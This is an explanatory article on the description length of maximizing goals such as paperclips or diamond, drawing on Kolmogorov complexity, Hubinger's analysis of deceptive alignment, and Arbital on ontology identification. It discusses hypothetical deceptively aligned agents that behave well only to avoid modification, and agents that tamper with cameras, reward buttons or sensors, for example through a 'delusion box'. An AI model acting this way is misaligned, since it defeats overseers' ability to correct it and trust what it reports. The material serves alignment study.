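# How many bits it takes to specify a goal such as "maximize paperclips"

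## How the length of a goal is measured

The description length of a goal is the number of bits in the shortest specification of that goal in a stated language. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how large this number is for goals such as "make as many paperclips as possible". The example comes from a thought experiment about a highly capable machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Suppose the machine already has a detailed model of the world, including what paperclips look like and how factories make them. Some writers think that giving it the goal would then take very few more bits, because the goal only has to refer to a concept the machine already has. Others think that a reference precise enough to guide the machine's actions would take far more.

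The number of bits matters because of the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the ends are sensible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that the repeated "more or less" is a hedge, and Bostrom names some of the exceptions. One concerns the length of the goal. He writes that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, since these would place "significant demands on memory". The agent may also need processing power to connect the goal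 to its decision-making machinery.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, extends the exception to intelligent agents and restricts the thesis to goals of "feasible complexity". He rules out a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years to read each time it consults it. Bostrom makes a milder claim that an agent has a reason to delete part of its goal if it finds that the part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to make a difference.

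None of these limits rules out a goal of a few dozen bits. The cheapest microcontroller could store it, though not the world model it refers to. But any machine large enough to worry about could also store a goal of a few million bits, so the memory exception alone doesn't make the dispute worth having. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents can exist. Length matters more for which goals agents are likely to end up with, if the process that produces them favours short specifications.

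Not everyone accepts the thesis. Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, replies that at least two of the three constraints Bostrom calls weak look strong. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that what a living thing learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If the same holds for machines, an agent's picture of the world is not neutral between goals and may already partly specify some of them. Those goals would need fewer extra bits than others under the measure defined below, so using the measure does not require accepting the thesis.

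### Goals as scoring functions

An agent's world model, W, is the part of the agent that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. A world state is one complete way things could be at a moment, as the world model represents it, and a history is a sequence of these states. A utility function, U, gives each state or history a number, with higher numbers for the ones the agent prefers.

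Armstrong describes the classical picture of a rational agent, which has a specific utility function and acts to maximize its expected value. In symbols, let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let P(h|π) be the probability that the world model gives to history h if the agent follows π. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

Σ P(h|π) × U(h),

where the sum runs over all histories. For the paperclip goal, U(h) is the number of paperclips in h. To get an agent that wants postage stamps, one replaces U and leaves the rest alone. In agents built this way, as Armstrong notes, the orthogonality thesis is trivially true. He adds that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings are not built this way, and have no clear and separate part to swap out.

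The paperclip goal can be called an outcome-maximizing objective. Such an objective scores whole states or histories of the world, and a higher score is always better. "Make a hundred paperclips" is not this kind of objective, because it is fully achieved once a hundred have been made.

### Kolmogorov complexity, with and without a world model

The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define K(x) as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, made up of an instruction to print zeros and a count of one million, which takes about 30 bits in their standard code. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern, so its shortest program is nearly a million bits long. Most strings are like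 the coin tosses, and at most one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program ten bits shorter than itself. The complexity of a function is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it, so the measure also applies to utility functions.

For an agent that already understands the world, the right measure of a goal's length is K(G|W), the complexity of the goal G given the agent's world model W. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) defines K(x|y) as the length of the shortest input from which a fixed reference computer produces x when it also has y as auxiliary information. Here x is the goal and y is the world model, so K(G|W) measures only what is left to specify once the computer has every fact and concept in W. K(G), the complexity of the goal alone, is unsuitable because a program for the paperclip goal that started from nothing would have to define metal, wire and shape before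 it could count anything.

The chain rule connects the two quantities. With W and G both written out as finite strings,

K(W,G) = K(W) + K(G|W), up to small terms.

The easy half of the proof appends the shortest program that produces G given W to the shortest program for W, which gives a program for the pair. The computer has to know where the first program stops, so *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity* (2011) uses the usual device, a program that marks its own end. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) calls such programs self-delimiting, and introduces them because they remove the need for separators and so simplify the theorems on adding complexities. The harder half shows that no joint description is much shorter than the combined length of these two programs. Claude Shannon's older theory of information, which deals with averages over a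 random source, has a matching equality, in which the uncertainty about a pair is the uncertainty about the first member plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once the first is known.

An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants stamps can share all of K(W), which may run to billions of bits, so the rule limits the dispute to the bits that remain. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses a similar sum in a toy analysis that Joe Carlsmith discusses in his report *Scheming AIs*. Hubinger adds up the complexity of the world model, the optimization procedure and the goal, and lets only the goal differ between agents. Carlsmith is not sure that real networks divide so cleanly. An agent with an unusual goal may need extra reasoning to pursue it, and that reasoning could take additional bits to specify.

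The "small terms" also matter. They stay below a fixed constant if the condition is the shortest program for W. If the condition is W itself, the error can grow with the logarithm of K(W), which is about 40 for a world model of a trillion bits. Forty bits is negligible compared with a trillion, but the goal itself may take only twenty. Anyone who wants K(G|W) to within a few bits therefore has to count it directly rather than subtract one very large number from another.

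All these lengths depend on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) states the theorem as K(m) ≤ K_M(m) + d_M, where K_M is the complexity measured on another machine M and d_M is a constant that does not depend on m. Grünwald and Vitányi explain the constant with a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. Adding this translator to any Java program gives a LISP program for the same object, so the shortest LISP program can be longer than the shortest Java program by at most a fixed overhead for the translator. This overhead is negligible for an object as long as a novel, but it might be much larger than a twenty-bit goal. Carlsmith says it is not clear to him when such constants matter.

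Grünwald and Vitányi note that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string. One can only approach the value from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs. A short specification that works would therefore show that the paperclip goal is short, but failed attempts to write one cannot show that it is long. That would take a general reason why every short candidate picks out something other than paperclips. Much of the dispute is about what it takes for a specification to "work".

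### Choosing one item from a list

The simplest way to refer to something in a world model is to number the model's concepts and give the right number. Each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the list, so singling out one of N items takes log₂ N bits, rounded up to a whole number. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a teletype with 32 characters, which needs five bits for each character. Carlsmith mentions that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. Picking out one of those words takes 19 bits, because 18 bits can distinguish only 262,144 items, while 19 can distinguish 524,288.

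The number of bits needed to pick an item from a list grows very slowly with the list's length. A list twice as long adds one bit, and a list a million times as long adds about twenty. Most of the intuition that goals take few bits to specify comes from this.

The figure of 19 bits is based on codes that all have the same length, which the reader knows in advance. If some items had shorter codes, "paperclip" might take only three or four bits, but the reader would then have to know where each code stops. If 0, 00 and 000 are all valid codes, the message 0000 could be 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000. A prefix code avoids this ambiguity by never letting one code be the beginning of another. In a small example from Grünwald and Vitányi, the numbers 1 to 4 have the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, so a reader can split 0111100 in only one way, into 1, 4, 2, 1.

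In such a scheme, a code of length L takes up a share 2^-L of a total that cannot exceed one, a rule known as the Kraft inequality. A one-bit code takes half of the total, so all the other items need longer codes that fit into the remaining half. A standard code for whole numbers uses about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits for the number n, where the later terms cover the bits that indicate the length. Item 15 takes about 9 bits, and item 500,000 takes about 28, compared with 19 in the fixed-length scheme. Whether a variable-length code gives paperclips a shorter code than the fixed-length scheme does thus depends on where they come in the list, and no theorem guarantees that they come near the front.

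We call the bits that select one concept in the world model that concept's address. An address may not fully specify a goal, because the agent must also be able to use the concept to score a history.

### Short to say, short to specify, easy to do

"Maximize paperclips" is 19 characters long, or 152 bits at eight bits a character, but that figure has no particular relation to K(G|W). In his essay *Occam's Razor*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity because a speaker uses labels for concepts the listener already stores. Shortening "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it" to "Fnord!" doesn't make the claim simpler, because the listener must first learn what the word stands for. People find Thor easier to grasp than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, yet a program that simulates the equations is far shorter than one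 that simulates Thor.

Yudkowsky's warning is about complexity measured from nothing. If we instead measure complexity given the agent's world model, W, a short label can be enough to specify the goal, as long as W already contains the concept that the speaker's word stands for. An English phrase feels complete to an English speaker because the speaker's mind fills in the rest, and an agent's world model may or may not do the same.

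A goal's length is separate from how hard it is to achieve. *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky's entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, gives the example of making the SHA512 hash of a digitized record of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that turns any file into a 512-bit number, and nobody knows how to control the result. The function takes a page or two of code, and the rest of the goal takes a sentence. Yet Yudkowsky writes that humans could not work out how to achieve this goal even if aliens offered to pay them for each success. Conversely, "Print this particular string of a million random digits" takes over three million bits to specify, but any computer can do it at once.

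If the aliens paid for paperclips instead, people would know how to start making them. Yudkowsky's version of the orthogonality thesis concerns how hard a goal is to achieve. Its strong form says that an agent is as tractable as its goal, and that wanting the goal for its own sake adds no complication. Bostrom's memory exception depends instead on the goal's length. A goal can be easy to achieve but long to specify, or the reverse, so the ease of making paperclips doesn't show how many bits it takes to specify them as a goal.

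In current writing, the phrase "goal complexity" covers both ideas. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) introduces it by comparing turning off a light switch with finding a suitable life partner, and grades agents by how well they break goals into subgoals and carry out plans. A footnote lists Kolmogorov complexity and the computing resources needed to achieve the goal as ways to measure goal complexity. The SHA512 goal would score low on one of these measures and high on the other.

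### Programs and parameters

For a trained neural network, the length of a goal also depends on how the simplicity of the network's algorithm is measured. Carlsmith distinguishes two measures. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity and likewise depends on the language chosen. Parameter simplicity is roughly the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, that the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly prefers this second measure because training has to use parameters sparingly, since an algorithm that uses fewer of them frees the others for something else that earns reward. He leaves open how to count the parameters devoted to one goal.

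He also warns against calling something simple merely because it is probable. If "simple" just means "likely beforehand", then the claim that training tends to produce simple goals is true by definition and implies nothing about paperclips. The claim has content only if simplicity is measured independently, in program bits or in parameters, and these two measures can disagree. A goal that takes 19 bits to write in Python, with the world model available as a library, might take one parameter or many thousands to install in a network, depending on how the network stores the concept and uses it to make decisions.

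## The case that a maximizing goal takes only a few bits

Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of maximizing paperclips, and that such a machine would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The paperclips it maximizes are those in its future lightcone, the region of space and time that a signal leaving the machine now could still reach. His other examples of simple goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating decimal places of pi without end. He makes the claim about ease of creation in a single sentence, in a passage that warns readers not to expect human motives in machines, and he doesn't estimate the length of any of these goals.

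His claim is also only comparative, so it would be true even if the paperclip goal took a thousand bits and human values took a million. In a footnote he adds that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal, even if we knew how to build the intelligence.

A stronger view is that the paperclip goal takes a few dozen bits at most, provided that the agent already understands the world. The best argument for this is that a capable agent needs to count paperclips for other purposes. Suppose a machine's only goal is to get postage stamps, and somebody offers it a stamp for every paperclip it makes. To decide whether to accept, it has to predict how many paperclips each of its plans would yield. A machine that couldn't do this wouldn't be very dangerous as a paperclip maximizer either. On this view, the world model already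 contains the concept of a paperclip and a way to calculate how many there would be, so the goal only has to specify which concept to use and what to do with the result.

Nineteen bits are enough to pick out one concept from a list as long as Webster's dictionary. Suppose the remaining instructions, such as "count" and "add up", come from a list of 32 basic operations, so each takes five bits. A goal that combines one concept with four operations then takes roughly 39 bits.

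### What all capable agents have in common

In a toy analysis, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub) compares whole agents and considers how much of the difference between them lies in their goals. The agents all behave perfectly during training, but for different reasons. One has the training objective, meaning whatever its designers are trying to get it to do, written out in full as its own goal. Another has a goal that refers to whatever the designers want, which the agent must find out. A third has an unrelated long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and behaves well only because the designers might otherwise change it. Hubinger calls the third agent deceptively aligned.

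He then divides each agent into a world model, an optimization procedure that looks for ways to achieve an objective, and the objective itself. He assumes the training tasks are so varied and difficult that no agent can do well without understanding the world and exactly what the designers want. The successful agents therefore differ only in their objectives. They have essentially the same world model, and essentially the same optimization procedure because each needs a general method for working out how to accomplish many kinds of task.

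To compare the objectives, Hubinger takes the simplest one of each kind. The agent with the training objective written out has to contain all of it, so its objective gets longer as the designers ask for something more complicated. The agent that refers to what the designers want needs the simplest reference that always leads to the right thing. The deceptive agent can have any target at all, as long as it cares about the target over the long term. Hubinger gives no formula, but his claim about this agent is easy to write down. The cost of its objective is

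c = the smallest value of K(G|W) among all long-term goals G.

The training objective doesn't appear in this expression. If the designers replace a thousand-bit objective with a million-bit one, c doesn't change, which is why Hubinger calls it "essentially fixed". Once the training objective is complicated enough, the deceptive agent is the simplest of the three.

Looking only at the simplest objective of each kind is a shortcut, and its error depends on how many other objectives there are and how much longer they are. A simplicity prior gives an objective of length L a probability roughly proportional to 2^-L. Suppose the simplest long-term goal takes 20 bits and a thousand others take 30 bits each. Each of the others is 1,024 times less likely than the simplest, so together they only about double the probability of getting some long-term goal, a difference of one bit. With a million others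 at 30 bits, the shortcut would be wrong by about ten bits, and long-term goals as a group would be more likely than Hubinger's comparison suggests.

The fixed term c is the number of bits needed to specify the simplest long-term goal, which need not be maximizing paperclips. If the paperclip goal takes 39 bits, then c is at most 39, but c could also be low because some other goal is short, even if the paperclip goal is long. Hubinger's looser argument from counting has the same limit. He says there is essentially one way to want exactly what the designers want and a huge number of ways to want something else. This makes an agent more likely to end up with some other goal, but it doesn't show how many bits any particular goal takes.

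Hubinger doesn't think real models will necessarily divide into these three parts, though he expects the conclusions to generalize. The argument also assumes that training tends to produce the simplest successful agent, whatever route it takes. He leans only slightly towards that view and analyses the alternative separately.

When Hubinger gave the analysis as a talk, a listener objected that the deceptive agent must be more complex than the others, since it needs its own goal, a model of the training process and a plan for exploiting it. This resembles Carlsmith's worry that unusual goals require extra reasoning. Hubinger replied that the agent uses more computation but doesn't need to store more. Its parameters contain something like "gold coins", and the goal can be that short because each time the agent runs, it works out from its world model that behaving well during training is the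 way to get them.

This makes the deceptive agent slower, and Hubinger accepts that a training process with a strong preference for fast algorithms would disfavor the agent. He doubts that developers will want such a process. His evidence is that language models trained to translate did worst on new text when they were only just large enough to fit their training data. This evidence is less clear than he suggests, because the number of parameters also limits how much a model can store, so the result bears on simplicity as well as speed.

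In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk gives a different reason to expect objectives to be short. He thinks the objective, the world model and the optimization procedure share one ontology, the set of basic things and categories the agent uses to represent the world. If so, the objective doesn't need its own machinery for recognizing paperclips in camera images or sales records. It can be a concept the world model already uses, or a weighted combination of several, and Kirk expects this to be "very simple to specify". He meant this as a criticism of Hubinger, since an agent that fully understands the training objective could refer to it just as briefly. But the point also supports the low figure for paperclips, and it follows naturally from Hubinger's assumption that every successful agent understands what the designers want.

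### A goal that only adds things up

The 39-bit estimate assumes that a few operations are enough to turn a concept into a goal. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives a definition that makes this plausible. Each paperclip scores in proportion to the number of seconds it lasts, and the total covers the whole lifetime of the universe. To write this out, divide the universe into small regions x and one-second steps t, and let n(x,t) be the number of paperclips in region x during step t of a history h. Then

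U(h) = Σₜ Σₓ n(x,t).

A thousand paperclips that last an hour score 3.6 million, as much as one paperclip that lasts about six weeks.

Yudkowsky notes that an agent meets the definition if, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. It doesn't have to find the best possible plan. The number of plans it considers depends on the optimization procedure and doesn't add to the length of the goal.

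Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, sets out an argument that the shortest goals tend to look like this formula. He offers it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking, without claiming that either of them would endorse it, and says that arguments about the simplicity of goals are inherently vague and speculative.

Ngo argues, in part, that additive goals are shorter because they ignore interactions. An agent can score each region and each second separately and add up the results, so the goal doesn't have to specify how paperclips in one place affect the value of paperclips in another. Someone who wanted paperclips spread evenly across the continents would have to add a rule for comparing the continents.

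A goal with a single target doesn't have to specify how to weigh targets or how they interact, which saves more bits when the alternative goal has many targets. A goal with ten targets needs ten weights if their values simply add up. If the value of each target also depends on how much there is of each of the others, each of the 45 pairs may need its own number too. Human preferences seem to contain many such interactions. For example, money is worth less to someone who has no time to spend it.

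However, adding up over possible histories saves no bits, because any agent that maximizes expected utility adds up P(h|π) × U(h), whatever U is. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips avoids risk, but it also computes this sum, using the square root of the number of paperclips as U(h).

Nor is a sum always shorter than the alternatives. If we replace the sum over time with a maximum, we get

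U(h) = maxₜ Σₓ n(x,t),

which scores a history by the largest number of paperclips that ever exist at once. This formula is about as long as the original, but it isn't additive over time. An agent with this goal would build towards a single peak and then have no reason to preserve its paperclips. Ngo's claim is best read as a claim about what happens when other things are equal. A complicated pattern of interactions makes a goal long, but a simple one may cost only a few bits or none.

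Ngo finds a human parallel in utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that aim to maximize total welfare. Some utilitarians define welfare by a list of goods, which takes a lot of specifying, others define it by the satisfaction of preferences, and hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. The most extreme hedonic utilitarians would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, whether or not any humans were there to feel it. Ngo sees these positions as different trade-offs between simplicity and keeping the values people already have. The parallel shows that reflective people can be drawn to an additive goal with unlimited scope, but not that the goal has a short description, since nobody yet knows how to specify pleasure in terms of neurons.

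### What a limit would add

The sum for the paperclip goal covers all places and times. Ngo argues that a more modest goal is usually longer, because its limits must also be specified. His example is a goal that applies only in "this room". The concept of a room depends on human customs and has many borderline cases. The goal would have to specify whether a paperclip in the doorway or inside the wall counts, and what happens if somebody removes the wall between two rooms. "In our lightcone" covers far more, but it relies on a concept from physics with a precise boundary.

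The standard code for whole numbers gives an idea of the cost of different limits.

| Limit | Utility function | What the limit adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Σₜ Σₓ n(x,t) | Nothing |
| A cap of one million paperclip-seconds | The smaller of 1,000,000 and the full sum | About 30 bits for the number, plus the operation "take the smaller" |
| A deadline at the end of 2100 | The same sum, only for t up to the end of 2100 | About 19 bits for the number, plus a comparison and a reference to the calendar |
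| A boundary around one room | The same sum, only for x inside the room | An address for the room, plus a rule for what counts as inside |

The cap and the deadline each add a few dozen bits, which roughly doubles a 39-bit goal but would add little to a thousand-bit goal. The number of bits the boundary needs depends on the world model. If the model already has a sharp concept of the room, the boundary might take about as many bits as the address for paperclips. If the goal must also specify how to treat borderline cases, the boundary could easily be longer than the rest of the goal.

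Some limits don't need a number. The goal "at least one paperclip exists" replaces the sum with a test of whether n(x,t) is ever above zero, and is about as short as the original. Ngo's argument therefore supports the claim that a goal with a specific, arbitrary limit is longer than the same goal without one, but it doesn't rule out a short goal that an agent could fully achieve.

The lightcone is an unusual boundary because a goal can often omit it. The total score is the sum of a part from inside the lightcone and a part from outside. If nothing the agent does can affect the outside, the expected score there is the same under every policy, so as long as it is finite, it makes no difference when the agent compares policies. An agent that cares about paperclips everywhere then behaves exactly like one that cares only about those within reach. Ngo mentions Alex Zhu's point that even "in our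 lightcone" becomes harder to interpret if there are many universes.

### Extending a goal into the long term

The broad scope that Hubinger's argument requires is concern for the distant future, since a deceptive agent without it would gain nothing by behaving well now. Hubinger thinks training could easily produce this concern. Early in training, agents pick up rough goals that happen to earn reward. In one experiment he describes, an agent playing a video game was supposed to collect a gold coin. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. An agent with a rough goal about coins in the current round of a game would only have to start caring about coins in all later time as well, which Hubinger calls "a really short and simple modification".

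Kirk disagrees, arguing that the world model and the optimization procedure must be able to plan for the long term, or at least represent it, before a goal can be about it. Even then, some goals depend on time in a way that makes them hard to extend to the long term. For example, an agent might learn to start wrapping up a task so that it can show the result to a person. This is useful only near the end of the attempt, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to want it forever. Kirk admits that this second point is sketchier and that he couldn't think of a good example, but he thinks Hubinger's claim rests mostly on an intuition he doesn't share.

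Kirk's first point is a problem for Hubinger's assumption that all the agents have the same world model. An agent that cares only about the present round might manage with a smaller one, unless the training tasks require predictions about the distant future. The point doesn't make the goal any longer, because the ability to represent the distant future is part of W and so doesn't add to K(G|W).

The formula for the paperclip goal helps show when Kirk's second point applies. The sum over t covers the times the world model represents. If the model represents only one round of a game, the sum stops at the end of the round, and the goal doesn't need to mention a deadline. If the agent later learns that the world continues after the round, the same formula can cover the longer future without extra bits. "Start wrapping up" is different because its meaning includes the end of the round. Paperclips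 are among the easiest targets to extend to later times, since whether something is a paperclip doesn't depend on the time. An agent could also acquire a goal with a built-in deadline, and training would then have to remove the deadline before the goal became long-term.

### Totals with no upper bound

Ngo's argument was originally about unbounded goals, which put no limit on how high the score can go. He thought these seemed even simpler than goals with a broad scope. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rational choice. Ngo took this as a sign that such goals have hidden complexity that appears when the agent reflects on them, so he changed the argument to use goals with a broad but definite scope.

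An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips runs into a problem in a version of the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle. Someone offers to toss a coin until it lands heads, and to give the agent 2ⁿ paperclips if the first heads comes on toss n. The probability of this is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible value of n adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected number of paperclips. There is no largest n, so the expected number is infinite.

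The agent therefore values the gamble more than any prize it could win. If it wins 1,024 paperclips, it will give them back, plus one more, to play again, and it would do the same after any other win. Before the first toss, it can foresee that it will trade its winnings for a gamble just like the one it already has and lose a paperclip in the process. Anyone who keeps offering the trade can collect the extra paperclip each time.

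One way to repair the goal is to pass the total number of paperclips, N, through a function that always rises but stays below a fixed ceiling, such as N/(N + k) for some positive constant k. The agent still always prefers more paperclips to fewer, so it still has a maximizing goal. The repair adds only a few operations and a value for k, and even a huge value has a short description if it is a round number. Specifying 10³⁰, for example, takes about 11 bits for the exponent in the same code, plus the instruction to raise ten to that power. But the goal is no longer additive, because the value of another paperclip now depends on how many exist elsewhere.

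Restricting the sum to the lightcone keeps the goal additive. If the agent is certain that the reachable universe contains a finite amount of matter, the number of paperclips has a maximum and nobody can offer the gamble. Being almost certain is not enough, because even a tiny probability of an infinite expected prize is worth an infinite amount. Garrabrant's objection adds a few dozen bits at most to the length of the goal. More importantly, it shows that a consistent agent may be unable to act on the shortest formula, and that the formula doesn't determine which repair the agent would choose.

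### Small objects and complicated goals

Ngo's argument points to targets even smaller than paperclips. Regions can be scored separately only if each is large enough to contain the whole target. A molecular pattern fits in a few nanometres and a paperclip in a few centimetres, but no small region contains freedom or justice. This is one reason Ngo, following Yudkowsky's more recent usage, speaks of squiggle maximizers, agents that fill the world with some small physical pattern of no value to anyone else. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky says that even the original paperclips were meant to be tiny paperclip-shaped molecules, which an AI had come to value although nobody intended it to.

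Yudkowsky, though, puts little weight on the objects being small or simple. In an exchange with Ngo, he said they could just as well be giant mechanical clocks. His argument depends on the objects having no value, even to someone with a very generous idea of what is valuable. He does think small objects are a natural guess, because if every object scores one point, an agent with a fixed amount of material scores highest by making each object as small as it can be while still counting. This reasoning doesn't depend on description length, so a goal that takes a million bits to specify could also lead to tiny objects.

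Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky put the odds at perhaps one in four. He said he had never considered the question and that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

He also said he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. He thinks the most obvious way this could happen is that training produces internal preferences much faster than evolution and learning produce them in people, and the AI keeps a significant fraction of them when it reflects on what it wants. He finds the second condition much less likely than the first. Another possibility is that a lot of strange, detailed noise gets into the first version of the process the AI uses to reflect on its goals, and stays there. Yudkowsky's argument for the danger of AI would hold whether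 the AI's goals were simple or complicated, so he doesn't need to show that they take only a few bits to specify.

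## The case that naming the target takes much more

The 39-bit estimate covers one concept and a few operations such as "count" and "add up". It assumes that the agent can apply "count" to the concept. Critics reply that specifying how to do this may take most of the bits needed for the goal. Paperclips are a poor first test of this reply, because people can disagree about what a paperclip is. Yudkowsky instead uses diamond, which has a precise physical definition.

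### The diamond maximizer

The task is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could, if somebody ran it on a large enough computer. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The atom counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds, which are bonds made of shared electrons, to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in this condition, as clocks travelling with the atoms would measure it. In symbols,

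U(h) = Σᵢ τᵢ(h),

where τᵢ(h) is the time that carbon atom i spends with exactly four carbon neighbours. Like the paperclip formula, this is a plain sum, and nothing in it depends on human customs.

The definition doesn't perfectly match the ordinary meaning of "diamond". Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has five carbon atoms in each molecule, and the middle one is bonded to the other four. The formula counts that atom as diamond. This mistake does no harm, because a maximizer would still make large crystals. The same carbon scores almost five times as much in a large crystal, where only atoms at the surface or at a flaw lack four carbon neighbours. Arbital accepts any precise definition, provided that the highest score goes to something people would see as diamond.

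Two common explanations of why it is hard to give a machine the right goal don't apply here, since diamond involves no complex human values and the computer can be as large as necessary. The agent still has to reason about the machine it runs on, any further agents it builds, and other agents that can predict what it will do. A simpler version of the problem removes these difficulties by sealing the computer off from the rest of the universe and leaving out other agents of the same kind, but it is still an open problem. According to Arbital, the main difficulty left is probably ontology identification, which means connecting a goal to a world model when the designer doesn't know what form the model will take.

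### Known outputs and unknown insides

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, to illustrate the difficulty. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output predictions of its sense data and rewards. AIXI considers every such program, gives more weight to shorter ones, drops those that predict wrongly, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but a finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs below a certain length and running time.

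Suppose we want AIXI-tl to maximize diamond instead of reward, and its only sensor is a webcam. We know what each program's output means, because the predicted bits have to match the bits that arrive from the webcam. Nothing else in the program has an agreed meaning. One program might store a list of atoms with their positions, another might store the strength of a field at every point in space, and a third might compress everything into a form no person could read. All three could predict the webcam's bits equally well, but a rule for finding diamond in the first would not work on the others.

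Arbital describes a hypothetical program that simulates a different universe, in which an intelligent civilization evolves and starts predicting AIXI's webcam. To get an amount of diamond out of this program, a rule would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and find a concept there that resembles diamond. Even then, the rule would succeed only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there is in AIXI's universe. No known rule can extract an amount of diamond from every program that predicts well.

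The example also weakens the argument that a machine offered a stamp for each paperclip must be able to count paperclips. AIXI only has to predict the payment. A program could do this by simulating every atom of the factory, the paperclips and the person who counts them. The number of paperclips might then appear only on the simulated person's notepad. If we used the notepad as the measure of success, the agent would do best by changing what the person writes.

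The argument from stamps is more convincing for machines with limited computing power. Simulating every atom in a factory takes far more computation than counting its products, so a realistic planner has good reason to keep a count. But AIXI shows that a machine can predict well without keeping a count.

### Rewarding pictures of diamonds

Since AIXI's outputs have a known meaning, an obvious shortcut is to reward it whenever the webcam shows a diamond. Arbital objects that the agent could build a device that takes control of the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds, which are much easier to make than real diamonds and score just as well.

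Arbital's *Environmental goals* makes the same point with a smaller task. A designer wants a machine to put one apricot on a plate, and a person presses a reward button whenever they see an apricot there. A weak machine can earn the reward only by putting an apricot on the plate. A more capable machine might make a fake that fools the person, press the button itself, rewire the connection between the button and the reward, or take over the reward signal directly. Adding a sensor to detect tampering helps only until the machine can tamper with that sensor too.

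Ring and Orseau gave a more formal version, which Hibbard (2011) discusses in *Model-based Utility Functions*. They add a "delusion box" to the world, a device that lets the agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it could earn without the box, where the highest possible reward is 1. An agent that tries to use the box can expect at least P, since it gets the full reward if the box exists. An agent that doesn't try can expect at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

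P > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent can earn 0.9 honestly, it will prefer the box once it is about 91 per cent sure that it exists. It can become more certain by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

The goal of keeping a sensor at a certain value takes few bits to specify because every hypothesis already outputs the sensor's value. A goal about diamond needs both an address and a readout, which is a procedure that computes the amount of diamond from a state of the model. If the model came with a list of categories and a way to count the members of each, the address would be enough. When the model is an arbitrary program, the readout must first decode the program's internal format, which could take far more bits than the address.

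### What counts as a paperclip

Diamond at least has a definition in terms of particles, whereas people recognize a paperclip by its shape and its purpose. Nearly everything in a desk drawer meets both criteria or neither, but an unusual maker might produce objects that meet only one.

| Object | Has the shape of a paperclip | Can hold sheets of paper together | Somebody made it to hold paper |
|---|---|---|---|
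| A paperclip that someone has straightened into a plain wire | No | No | Yes |
| A microscopic copy made by a maximizer | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary-sized clip made by a maximizer after the last sheet of paper is gone | Yes | Only if we count paper that doesn't exist | No |
| A staple | No | Yes | Yes |

People can leave such cases undecided because little depends on them. A utility function must assign a number to every history, so specifying one means settling them all. The answers also matter much more to a maximizer than to a stationery company. Whether microscopic copies count has never come up before, but if they count, a maximizer has no reason to make any other kind and would fill the universe with them.

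*but what if we actually want to maximize paperclips*, a partly humorous essay, works through some of these choices. The smallest clip would be a wire one atom thick, but it would stop being a paperclip if a single atom moved. Very large clips would last longer, but gravity would pull a clip the size of the Moon out of shape. The essay concludes that maximizing paperclips is impossible, so the thought experiment fails. Several commenters reply that physical limits only determine what the maximum looks like.

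Yudkowsky's definition settles the trade-off between number and durability, since each paperclip scores in proportion to how long it lasts. If a clip of mass m lasts for time L(m), a total mass M scores

M × L(m)/m.

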